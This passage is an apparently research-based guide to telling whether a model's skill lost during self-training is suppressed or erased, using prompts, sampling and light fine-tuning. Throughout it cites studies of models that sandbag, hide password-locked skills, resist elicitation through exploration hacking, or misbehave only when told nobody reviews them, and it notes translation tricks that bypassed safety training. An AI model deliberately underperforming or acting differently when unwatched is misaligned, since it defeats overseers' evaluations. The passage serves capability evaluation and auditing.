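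If a judge has rewarded long, courteous answers for several rounds, the post-loop model may put length and courtesy ahead of being right. The tester can tell the model that only the final answer counts, or that the working must be complete, without hinting at how to solve the problem. An improvement then suggests that the loop changed the model's default priorities.

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), three models followed formatting instructions 67% to 87% of the time while also doing another task. A one-sentence closing reminder to follow those instructions raised compliance to between 90% and 100%, which in most cases was higher than without the extra task. A tester who gave such a reminder only to the post-loop model could therefore mistake a general improvement for a full recovery.

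We can conclude much less from an instruction that fails than from one that works. Asking the smaller Qwen model for complete, unbiased and accurate information raised the share of recovered facts by only 0.4 points. Two other prompts recovered about twice as many facts, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first prompt that the model didn't know the rest.

### Worked examples, and whether they teach

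Worked examples often show the model what kind of answer the tester wants more clearly than a description would. The tester should fix the number, order and source of the examples, and give the same ones to both checkpoints. However, examples can also teach the skill being tested. A model that never knew how to sort customer complaints by urgency might work out the rule from ten sorted complaints, so its success would not show that the skill had survived self-training.

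To check whether the examples taught the model the rule, the tester can keep the ten complaints and the same set of labels but assign the labels at random. The examples then still show the format and the subject but no longer contain the rule. If the post-loop model sorts new complaints correctly after seeing them, it can't have learned the rule from them. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that knows the rule may copy the wrong labels anyway. Codex, for example, wrote worse code after buggy examples even though it could write better code. Consistently wrong labels make this problem worse, because they demonstrate a different rule that the model can learn.

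Examples from an unrelated task can recover a skill without teaching it. Casademunt and colleagues gave a censored model 16 of its own answers to general questions about common misconceptions, after another model had removed the false ones. None of the examples concerned Chinese politics, so they could not have taught the model the facts it was censoring. Random chat exchanges with no connection to truthfulness also made its answers noticeably more honest, which weakens the idea that the model was following an example of honesty. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that the censorship training has less effect once earlier conversation fills the context. More examples did not help, and for Qwen3-32B the benefit shrank when they went from 16 to 32.

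The most direct control is to give the same prompt to a comparable model that never had the skill. If its score rises as much as the self-trained model's, both models are probably learning the skill from the examples.

Examples in the prompt can also lower a score. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed several models to underperform on multiple-choice tests, then added five correctly answered questions to the prompt (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*). Qwen3-32B's score on MMLU rose from 27.3% to 73.0%. But a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score fell from 24.3% to 15.6% on MMLU and from 16.5% to 6.4% on a school science test.

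Guessing among four options gives a score of about 25%. A model that answers in a readable format but scores 6.4% is very probably recognising the right answers and avoiding them. A score far below chance is therefore evidence that the model still has the skill.

### Prompting models with a known hidden skill

All these tests are easier to trust once someone has tried them on models known to have the missing skill, as Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues did in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They trained password-locked models to hide their ability to answer multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction and to solve programming problems. They also trained some of the models with circuit-breaking, which makes a model's internal representations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing.

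On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, though the circuit-broken ones were harder and combining several techniques worked best on them. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability from the circuit-broken models, including a type that trains the model not to refuse.

Niyigaba and colleagues later ran two of the same techniques, the set of five worked examples and prefilling, on the same two kinds of locked model. In prefilling, the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Here, the opening words were a phrase committing the model to give the correct answer.

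| Locked Mistral model | Accuracy with prefilling | Accuracy with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base version | 57.0% | 57.8% |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| Circuit-broken, base version | 60.8% | 26.8% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 25.4% | 28.1% |

Either technique worked on the ordinary locks. On the circuit-broken base model, accuracy stayed near chance with worked examples but reached 60.8% with prefilling, so a tester who tried only examples would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing. Both techniques failed on the instruction-tuned version.

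The difference between multiple choice and programming may be due to the length of the answer. For a multiple-choice question, the prompt only has to get the model to produce one correct letter. A program needs hundreds of correct tokens in a row, and the model can return to its locked behavior at any of them. If so, prompting will be a weaker test for proofs, essays and code than for questions with one-word answers.

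### Moving the task away from the training data

A self-training loop changes behaviour most on prompts that resemble its training data, so the next test presents the same task in an unfamiliar form. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan developed a systematic version of this test in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They proposed that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt belongs to, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model may therefore still have the older skill but apply the newer one instead.

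Their method, conjugate prompting, disguises the prompt. Write f for the model, x for the question and s for a reversible change such as translation into another language. The tester then computes

s⁻¹(f(s(x)))

in place of f(x). In other words, the tester translates the question, lets the model answer, and translates the answer back. The change s must preserve the task while making it look unlike the fine-tuning data. Since most such data was in English, Kotha and colleagues used other languages. They reported that this recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and some of the everyday reasoning that training on code had weakened. It also brought back harmful answers that safety training had suppressed in ChatGPT.

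Two prompt changes that fail separately may succeed together. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to hide a secret word. Asking in another language failed, and so did asking for the word's translation, because the model still refused. Asking for the translation and also prefilling the start of the model's reply worked far more often. According to the paper, training had suppressed the English word but not its equivalents in other languages.

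A failed translation test can also be misleading, because the loop may have damaged the other language. Thede and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered robustness across languages by up to 29.4% for Llama models. The tester can check for this by translating a second task that the post-loop model still does well in English. If the model scores 20 points lower on that task in Portuguese than in English, a similar shortfall on the lost skill probably comes from the language. The test can also produce a false success if a strong language model does the translating, because it may correct a mistake when translating the answer back. The tester should therefore grade the untranslated answer where possible.

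Translating a problem into another language is one way to disguise it. If the self-training loop included Hindi and Portuguese, the model is already used to both, so the tester needs a different disguise, such as writing a mathematics problem as a letter from a shopkeeper.

### Drawing many samples

The last test samples many answers using the best prompt found so far. It should come after the prompt search because sampling with a poor prompt wastes most of the effort. Ten ordinary answers from DeepSeek-R1 recovered 26.1% of the censored facts, while a single answer after 16 worked examples mentioned 74.4% of them on average.

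The Codex paper gave the standard way to estimate pass@k. If c of n samples are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. On the binary-digits problem, majority voting left only 8 correct samples out of 128. Pass@1 had fallen from 81% to 6%, but pass@32 had only fallen from practically 100% to 91%.

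That looks like a skill the model still has, but the answer to the problem is a small whole number, and careless counting will sometimes produce it. Multiple-choice questions are worse, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@32 of 99.99%. Repeated sampling is informative only when a lucky answer is very unlikely, or when the tester reads the working of the correct samples. Running the same number of samples on a model without the skill shows how much luck contributes. The temperature must also be the same for both checkpoints, and trying several settings is worthwhile because a higher temperature can partly reverse the narrowing that a loop causes.

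If pass@1 falls and pass@k holds steady, the loop has made correct answers rarer, but the model can still produce them. That favours a change in default behaviour or reliability over the destruction of the skill. A fall in both does not prove that the skill was destroyed. The two-answer example, in which each round squares the odds, shows this if the careful answer is the correct one.

| Round | Chance of the careful answer (pass@1) | pass@32 |
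|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | about 100% |
| 1 | 31% | about 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 4% | 71% |
| 4 | 0.15% | 5% |

Pass@32 barely changes for two rounds, then collapses by the fourth. The same process operates throughout, and nothing in it removes the ability to write the careful answer. A fall in both measures means ordinary sampling no longer elicits the skill. The skill may have been erased or strongly suppressed, and a better prompt or a little fine-tuning might still show which.

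Sometimes pass@1 and pass@k move in opposite directions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way, rewarding correct final answers to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 on grade-school problems but slightly lowered pass@32. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both. They suggest that after fine-tuning on worked solutions, the model mostly refined what it had already seen, whereas without that fine-tuning it had to explore.

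The fall in pass@32 is the more useful result for a tester, because pass@1 alone would have shown steady improvement while the model was losing access to some correct solutions. The rise in the other pipeline needs more caution, because Bansal and colleagues gave the untrained checkpoints eight worked examples and the trained models none, so the prompt changed along with the weights. A rise in pass@32 also doesn't prove that a skill is new. If training lifts a problem's solve rate from 0.1% to 5%, pass@32 goes from 3% to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

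### Recovering variety

A model can lose variety without giving wrong answers. It may, for example, tell the same good joke about coffee every time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of this loss to human raters, who prefer familiar text even when two answers are equally correct. They show that training on such preferences raises the original model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. The same sharpening happens when a model rewards itself for likely answers.

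One remedy is to ask the model for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. On creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct prompting and recovered 66.8% of the original model's diversity. The increase could come from the instruction itself, since a request for five jokes practically forces the model to write different ones. A test with American states gives better evidence. Models asked directly to name a state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution, it gave probabilities close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of pre-training text, a match that merely avoiding repetition would not produce.

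*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well as the prompt with probabilities, so the probabilities may not be the important part. With up to 50 answers, coverage on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 88.6% for the plain request and 89.8% for the version with probabilities. On GPT-4o, it was 89.8% for the plain request and 84.3% for the version with probabilities.

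A model that can describe a range of answers may still fail to produce that range. *Sample What You Say* (2026) discusses experiments by Jang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models described a distribution correctly but kept giving one answer when asked to draw from it. The gap between description and sampling widened at each stage of post-training. To find out whether a model can still vary its answers, a tester therefore has to collect separate answers and measure how much they vary.

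### What a failed search is worth

If none of this works, the model may still have the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues used a password to lock the mathematical skill of one of their models, and that model did not improve at all when given worked examples. Prompts can also fail to bring out skills that nobody has locked. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. They could get the right picture by adjusting the network's internal activity much earlier in training than they could with any ordinary prompt.

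A large number of failures is also weak evidence that a skill is lost if every test item used the same instruction, because only one prompt has been tried. One of the Greek-trained models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* had learned only to reason in Greek, and it failed to reason in English on all 1,000 test items when explicitly told to. The paper still treats English reasoning as something the training had made conditional, and it had not tried worked examples.

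A failed search is more informative if the tester knows how often the same search recovers skills that are definitely present. Suppose the missing skill initially seems equally likely to be hidden or gone. If the search recovers 90% of the skills hidden in a set of locked models, a failure leaves a 9% chance that the missing skill is hidden (0.1/1.1). If it recovers only 30%, the chance is 41% (0.7/1.7).

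Those figures assume that the locked models are as hard to unlock as the one under test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training or reasoning they do during the test. If so, the true success rate would be lower than 90%, and a failed search would be weaker evidence that the model has lost the skill.

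## Recovering the skill with a small amount of training

If no prompt brings the skill back, the tester can train a copy of the post-loop model on a few correct examples. This often works where prompting fails, but a success is harder to interpret because training changes the weights, and almost any model will improve at a task if trained on enough examples. The tester therefore needs to measure the score at several training set sizes to find how few examples are enough.

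### The procedure

The tester first splits a collection of problems into three sets: a demonstration set with correct answers to train on, a validation set to help decide when to stop training, and a test set for the final score. The self-training loop should not have trained on any of these problems, and the test problems should not be close copies of the demonstrations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers fine-tuned several models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most of the models then won nearly every game. Their opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstration.

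Next, the tester trains separate copies of the post-loop model on 1, 4, 16, 64 and 512 demonstrations and plots the score against the number of demonstrations. Each size needs several runs with different demonstrations, because small sets give erratic results. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to underperform and then tried to restore its score by fine-tuning all its weights on correct answers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

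| Demonstrations | General knowledge (MMLU) | School science (ARC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 63.6% ± 19.3 | 77.0% ± 32.4 |
| 8 | 66.0% ± 13.1 | 79.4% ± 25.0 |
| 16 | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 91.8% ± 1.0 |

Going from 4 demonstrations to 16 raised the averages by 10 to 15 points and almost removed the differences between runs. With 4, a single run could have made recovery look complete or almost absent.

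The pre-loop checkpoint should get the same training, because demonstrations also help models that have lost nothing. One of the locked models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gained 13 points on a set of hacking exercises when given its password, but about 35 points after fine-tuning on a single demonstration. A tester who took the 13-point gap as the size of the loss would report a recovery of about 270%. The recovery fraction avoids this error by using the pre-loop model's score after the same training. Models without a hidden skill sometimes gained about 10 points, so a control model that never learned the skill is also necessary.

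### What password-locked models show

Most of the evidence for this method comes from the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built. They trained each model to give a strong answer when a password appeared at both ends of the prompt, and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. For programming and mathematics, the locked models had 7 billion parameters and the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which doesn't help solve the problem.

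A locked model has two known scores. Its score without the password is the starting point, and its score with the password shows how much skill is hidden. A recovery method has to close the gap between the two scores without using the password.

The four main tasks were writing C++ programs (3,837 problems), solving competition mathematics problems (12,500), explaining the error in a faulty program (3,726) and answering MMLU multiple-choice questions (15,439). Greenblatt and colleagues used 40% of the problems to lock the models, 30% for recovery and 20% for scoring. They used the remaining 10% to train the weak model, which barely attempted the tasks without this training.

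On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU, where each answer is one of four letters, needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise. A single letter carries at most two bits, while a worked solution demonstrates the wanted behaviour over hundreds of tokens. However, they used a learning rate ten times smaller for MMLU, which may account for part of the difference.

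Scores nearly matched those with the password on every task except explaining errors. The hidden skill in that task came partly from reinforcement learning, and imitating the reference explanations did not fully recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues nearly closed the gap by using explanations written by the strong model instead.

Poor demonstrations limited how much of the skill the locked models recovered. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password, and adding more of these answers did not help. So if the curve flattens below the pre-loop model's score, poor demonstrations may be the cause.

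On two of the four tasks, scores also rose slightly when the training answers came from the weak model that the locked model was already imitating, so good demonstrations can't explain this gain. Greenblatt and colleagues call the effect spurious, and it was strongest when they trained for four times as many passes as usual. A tester can check for it by training another copy of the post-loop model on that model's current answers. Those answers contain nothing new, so any improvement comes from the act of training.

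### Whether recovery spreads to other tasks

The tester may have good demonstrations for only part of a skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics and found that the models fully recovered their skill in the other branches. Recovery also spread between programming and mathematics in a model locked on both, but it spread less evenly across the subjects in MMLU. Much of this spread still occurred when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker from the start.

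*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports less encouraging results. A model that underperformed on many tasks improved on most of them after training on almost any one. But a model that underperformed only on hacking exercises did not improve on them after training on other tasks. Training it on one reasoning demonstration raised its score on similar reasoning problems by 7 points and left its hacking score unchanged. If a self-training loop has suppressed one narrow skill, the tester needs demonstrations of that skill.

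A gain that spreads to tasks outside the training data doesn't prove suppression either. An ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one programming transcript, as much as it gained from training directly on the reasoning tasks.

### How far the results carry to self-trained models

Greenblatt and colleagues locked most of their models by fine-tuning them after they had already learned the skill. Fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that are easy to undo, so the team also tried locking models from the start of training. They used transformers with 18 million parameters, trained to apply a chain of simple functions to four digits. In the weak answers, half of the 32 functions did nothing. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to recover as models locked by later fine-tuning, though the total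 was still small. Models locked with more data were also harder to unlock.

A self-training loop starts with a model that already has the skill, which resembles the easier case. But a long loop may resemble a lock trained on a lot of data, and recovering the skill could then take more demonstrations than it did in the main experiments.

Another variation is closer to what a self-training loop might do. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish, where it also used a different notation for formulas. They used no password, and the model saw no good Spanish answers during this training. Training it on a few was then enough to recover the skill. If a loop suppresses a skill only on prompts resembling its training data, the suppression might be just as easy to reverse.

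Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. A locked model may follow a simple rule, such as checking for a phrase, while natural suppression could depend on the context in much more complicated ways. They had also trained the strong answers into the locked models, which probably made those answers easier to recover than an ordinary skill. When a skill disappears during self-training, the cause is more likely to be accidental, so failing to recover it with 4 or 16 demonstrations is weak evidence that the model has lost it.

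### Who should write the demonstrations

The pre-loop checkpoint is usually the best source of training answers, as long as someone checks them. The post-loop model could once write in the same style and probably still can. The answers also use only methods the model had learned before the loop began, so training on them is less likely to teach it something new.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used an earlier checkpoint in this way in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, completely obedient identity. The model had refused every harmful request in a standard test before this fine-tuning, and it refused none afterwards. They then had the original checkpoint write refusals to ten harmful requests and trained the damaged model on these refusals for ten passes. After this training, it refused about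 99% of the test requests.

That is a striking recovery from ten examples, but refusing is easy to teach. A model that refused everything would also score perfectly on a test containing only harmful requests. A tester using this method should add harmless requests and check that the model still answers them.

Demonstrations from people or stronger models are riskier because they can introduce knowledge the model never had, and their style may be hard for it to reproduce. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that reasoning models often develop a distinctive way of reasoning, and that training on another model's transcripts could disrupt it. Longer explanations could also push the answers past the length limit, as they did in the distillation experiment by Xu and colleagues.

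The programming results of Greenblatt and colleagues may be overly optimistic for a related reason. GPT-4 wrote both the demonstrations and the programs from which the locked model had learned its strong answers, so the demonstrations were very close in style to the skill that the lock was hiding.

If the pre-loop checkpoint no longer exists, the tester can train the post-loop model on its own rare correct answers. For the binary-digits problem, the tester could read the eight correct samples, discard any that were right by luck, and train on the rest. The model would then learn only from answers it could already produce.

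### Which weights to train

The evidence does not clearly favour either full fine-tuning or LoRA. When Niyigaba and colleagues told models to underperform and then trained them on four demonstrations, full fine-tuning produced MMLU scores 2 to 7 points higher than LoRA did, but its results varied more between runs.

Both methods did badly on two password-locked Mistral models. LoRA reached an average accuracy of 39.2% on one model and 21.5% on the other, and full fine-tuning reached 28.2% and 17.8%. Prefilling had brought both models above 50% without any training. A tester who used only fine-tuning would have missed skills that prefilling easily revealed.

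The number of demonstrations probably explains much of the difference between these results and those of Greenblatt and colleagues. The locked Mistral models answered multiple-choice questions, a type of task for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues mostly used sets of four. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested eleven locked models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* and still consider fine-tuning the most reliable method that changes the weights.

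Training fewer weights can make the test more sensitive. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave five models bad habits that appeared only when the system prompt said nobody would review their answers. One model left out safety warnings, for example. The researchers then fine-tuned only a random selection of each model's weights on 450 obvious examples of its habit, without that system prompt, and did the same with a control that lacked the habit.

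When training updated 5% of the weights, the models that already had a habit showed it more strongly afterward than the controls did. Updating too many weights let the controls catch up, and updating too few taught neither group anything. The best share was 3% to 10% for most habits but 10% to 50% for leaving a task unfinished, so a tester needs to try several shares.

The method also worked on a habit that nobody had deliberately trained. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes pretends to have run code. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of its adapter weights on examples of this, the model reached 64% of the level that training the whole adapter produced. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search did not find in the model. A model can easily do all of these things, so the method may not work as well for a skill such as writing proofs.

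### Learning rate and stopping point

The learning rate sets the size of each update. A rate that is too low may not bring back a skill the model still has, while one that is too high can damage other skills. Greenblatt and colleagues used 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for long answers when training all the weights, while Kane and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for adapters in one set of experiments. Full fine-tuning and adapters respond differently to the same rate, so these figures are not interchangeable. A tester should try several rates and compare them on the validation set.

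Training on a few examples can still involve many updates. Greenblatt and colleagues made 256, 512 or 1,024 passes over a single demonstration, and one, two or four passes over 512 demonstrations. Using few demonstrations limits the information the training can supply, but repeated passes over them can still disturb the rest of the network.

They then reported results for the number of passes with the best average score on the test problems, which makes the recovery look slightly better than it was. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* also uses the stopping point with the largest gain. Choosing the stopping point on a separate validation set avoids this problem.

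A developer who only wants to repair the model can also transfer selected parameters into it and then fine-tune it briefly at a low learning rate. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026), this worked much better than fine-tuning alone. It is not a good test of whether the skill survived, because the transferred parameters may bring the skill with them.

### Recovering facts that the training did not contain

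Zheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the recovery training could not have supplied the missing answers. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates on the new questions, accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the old facts had survived, they took checkpoints from throughout this process, trained each one for a single pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Knowing one invented person's birthday does not help with another's, so this training could restore the habit of answering such questions but could not supply the facts in the test. Accuracy on the other half was still nearly 100% for the checkpoint at 150 updates, and 96% at the end of the new task, after 62,500 updates.

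The two accuracy figures also use different standards. The score that fell to 10% counted an answer as right if its first token was correct. The recovered score requires the whole answer to match, so the recovered model did far better on a stricter test.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning a fall in performance that does not reflect a loss of knowledge. They found similar swings when training Llama 3 8B on eight real tasks in sequence. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then recovered while the model was training on another task.

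The missing 4% at the end of the biography experiment may be a real loss, like the slow decline that Palit and colleagues saw. Tests of the network's internals are needed to show what happens to the weights in the first 150 updates.

The half-and-half design works well for facts but not for every skill. Half of the old questions is far more data than light fine-tuning uses, and training on that much was safe only because the facts were independent of one another. If a model had lost its ability to do algebra, training it on half of a large collection of algebra problems could teach it to solve the other half. For skills like that, the number of examples has to stay small.

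### Reinforcement learning as a recovery method

If nobody can write good demonstrations but a checker or a person can recognise a correct answer, the tester can use reinforcement learning. This method can only reinforce successes the model already produces.

Greenblatt and colleagues used expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model answered 640 problems, and they trained it on the best 64 answers. If the model initially solves 1% of the problems, about 6 of its 640 answers are correct. All of them are among the best 64, so roughly 10% of the training answers are correct. If training raises the model's solve rate to 10%, the next round will produce about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set.

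If the solve rate is 0.1%, there is a 53% chance that none of the 640 answers is correct. In that case, the model trains on 64 wrong answers. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem, fails for a similar reason. If every answer in the group is wrong, they all receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The table shows how quickly the chance of finding a correct answer falls.

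| Solve rate | At least one correct in 16 answers | At least one correct in 640 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | about 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 6% |

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors, but it did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and almost never reached a correct answer that could be rewarded. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their weak answers were imitations of strong ones, so some attempts were good enough to reward. If a skill were suppressed naturally, there might be no such attempts.

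Repeated sampling can therefore show in advance whether reinforcement learning is worth trying. A model that solves the binary-digits problem in 6% of samples produces some correct answers to reinforce. In the two-answer example, the careful answer had a probability of only 0.15% after four rounds, so a group of 16 answers would include it about 2% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can also make the target skill worse. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for correct answers to one geometry problem. The model solved the problem in 10 of 16 samples at the start and in none after 200 updates. A tester who saw only the final score might have concluded that the model could not solve the problem.

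If the judge in the original loop gave higher scores to long and courteous answers, using it again would probably reinforce the change the tester is trying to reverse. It would be safer to base the reward on a program that checks the answers, or on grades from people who haven't seen the judge's scores.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that a model can learn to keep reinforcement learning from surfacing a skill it has.

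### Weak demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning

A few mediocre demonstrations may get the model to attempt the task properly again, and reinforcement learning can then reward its best attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this by training locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, a somewhat stronger model than Pythia-1B, before reinforcement learning. The models often reached high scores in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone. This worked best when they stopped the initial fine-tuning earlier than the validation scores suggested.

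*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examines combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning in models trained to sandbag. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, and the only supervision came from weaker models. Demonstrations from a moderately weaker supervisor were enough to restore nearly full performance. Those from a much weaker supervisor were not, but adding reinforcement learning closed the remaining gap.

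Reinforcement learning without the demonstrations almost always led to reward hacking, where the model earns reward without doing the task well. A weak supervisor makes this easier because it sometimes rewards work that only looks good. Training on the demonstrations helped by getting the model to stop sandbagging before reinforcement learning began.

This means a tester can use demonstrations that are weaker than the missing skill. If the recovered model clearly outperforms its supervisor, it did not simply copy the supervisor's answers. It might still have learned something during reinforcement learning, so the tester still needs to compare it with a control model that never learned the skill.

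The combination worked only when the models could not tell training from deployment. If they could, they might perform well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. A self-trained model that isn't deliberately sandbagging can have a milder version of this problem, because its recovered skill may depend on the prompt format used in the recovery training. The final test should use the ordinary system prompt and chat template, with nothing to mark it as a continuation of the training.

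### Side effects on other skills

Training a model to recover one skill can suppress others. Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on three mathematics problems in turn. The model at first solved the first problem in 6 of 16 samples, and then in all 16 after training on it. After training on the second problem, it solved the first in only 8 samples, and by the end of training on the third, in 11.

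Cui and colleagues then trained the model on the first problem again. They also tracked four variants of a prism-volume problem, two of which the model had trained on in the previous stages, and a separate set of 192 problems.

| Updates | First problem | Four prism problems | Separate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/16 | 64/64 | 78.1% |
| 25 | 10/16 | 22/64 | 74.0% |
| 100 | 12/16 | 17/64 | 73.4% |
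| 200 | 16/16 | 23/64 | 75.0% |

The model relearned the first problem completely, but its success on the prism problems dropped from 64 of 64 samples to 23. The 3-point drop on the separate set is only about 6 problems and could be partly noise. The drop on the prism problems is much too large to be noise, although it comes from a single training run. Accuracy fell by 2.0 and 1.4 points on the full versions of the two benchmarks from which the separate set came.

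Most of the decline on the prism problems happened in the first 25 updates, before the model had improved at all on the problem it was practising. This sudden fall resembles the one Zheng and colleagues saw in their first 150 updates. The prism skill may have been just as recoverable, but Cui and colleagues report no attempt to bring it back. The perfect score on the practised problem is weak evidence of broader ability, because the model was tested on the same problem it had trained on.

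A 2-billion-parameter version reacted differently. It learned its first problem and continued to solve it in all 16 samples throughout the next two stages.

Given these results, a tester checking several missing skills should start each test from a fresh copy of the post-loop checkpoint. If the tester recovers the skills one after another in the same model, training for the first could suppress the second and make it look lost. The tester should also score a fixed set of unrelated skills before training and at every saved checkpoint, starting within the first few dozen updates. A developer who plans to keep using the recovered model needs those scores even more, since the training that restored one skill may have weakened others that nobody was checking.

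## Telling recovery from re-teaching

When a score returns after fine-tuning, even a few training examples may have taught the skill again. To find out, the tester needs to know how much the same training improves the score of a model that has nothing to recover.

### Three models, the same training

The basic design trains three models on the same demonstrations in the same order, with the same learning rate and number of updates, then evaluates them with the same prompt and grader. The first is the post-loop model, which is the one being tested. The second is the pre-loop checkpoint, which certainly has the skill, so its score shows how well such a model does after this training. The third is the never-learned control, a comparable model that never had the skill, so its score shows how much the examples teach.

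Write post₀ and post₁ for the post-loop model's scores before and after the training, and pre₁ for the pre-loop model's score after it. The recovery fraction is

R = (post₁ − post₀) / (pre₁ − post₀).

It is 0 if the training doesn't help the post-loop model and 1 if that model catches up with the pre-loop model. The invented scores below show two cases that differ only in the control.

| Model | Before training | After training, case A | After training, case B |
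|---|---|---|---|
| Post-loop | 20% | 68% | 68% |
| Pre-loop | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Never-learned control | 20% | 30% | 64% |

The recovery fraction is 48/60, or 80%, in both cases. In case A, the control gains 10 points, so teaching explains little of the post-loop model's 48-point gain. In case B, the control gains 44 points, so teaching could explain almost all of it. A tester without the control could not tell the two cases apart. Measuring recovery against the pre-loop model's old score of 70% would raise the apparent fraction to 96%.

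Subtracting the control's gain from the post-loop model's gain leaves 38 points in case A and 4 in case B. This correction is rough because scores can't rise above 100%. With enough training, all three models score near the top, whatever they knew at the start. The comparison is therefore more informative with a small training set, before the control catches up. The recovery fraction becomes unstable when the gap in its denominator is only a few points, so the tester should report the raw scores with it.

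*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* shows why improvement after training is, on its own, poor evidence of a hidden skill. Training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every model the researchers had built to underperform. But it also improved some ordinary models, which had nothing to recover. The team trying to identify the underperforming models classified only two of five correctly, even when allowed to train them.

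### Finding a model that never had the skill

The control is the hardest of the three models to obtain. For small models, researchers can train one from scratch on data that leaves the skill out. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used such a model, called an oracle, in experiments on languages and arithmetic with networks of 100 to 300 million parameters. The researchers took a model that already had the skill and trained it to imitate the oracle's outputs. According to a summary in a later paper by Zhe Zhou, the imitator still recovered the skill faster than the oracle learned it. Two models that behave alike before training can therefore gain the skill at different speeds.

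Nobody is likely to pre-train a second large model without algebra for this test. A smaller model or an early pre-training checkpoint is a cheaper substitute, but it may learn everything more slowly. The post-loop model would then seem to be recovering a skill when it was only a faster learner. To check, the tester can train both models on something neither has seen, such as an invented notation. If the post-loop model learns the notation faster too, its faster progress on the missing skill is weak evidence of recovery.

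The tester can also keep the post-loop model and change the task. For example, if a model has stopped translating into Portuguese, the tester can train one copy on Portuguese sentences and another on the same number of sentences in an invented language of similar difficulty. This avoids comparing different networks, although the tester can't easily know whether the two languages are equally difficult.

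### Relearning savings

A tester can also fix the target score and count how much training each model needs to reach it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, used this idea in 1885 to study his own memory. He found that he could relearn material he seemed to have forgotten in less time than it had first taken. The reduction is called savings:

savings = 1 − (updates to relearn) / (updates to learn for the first time).

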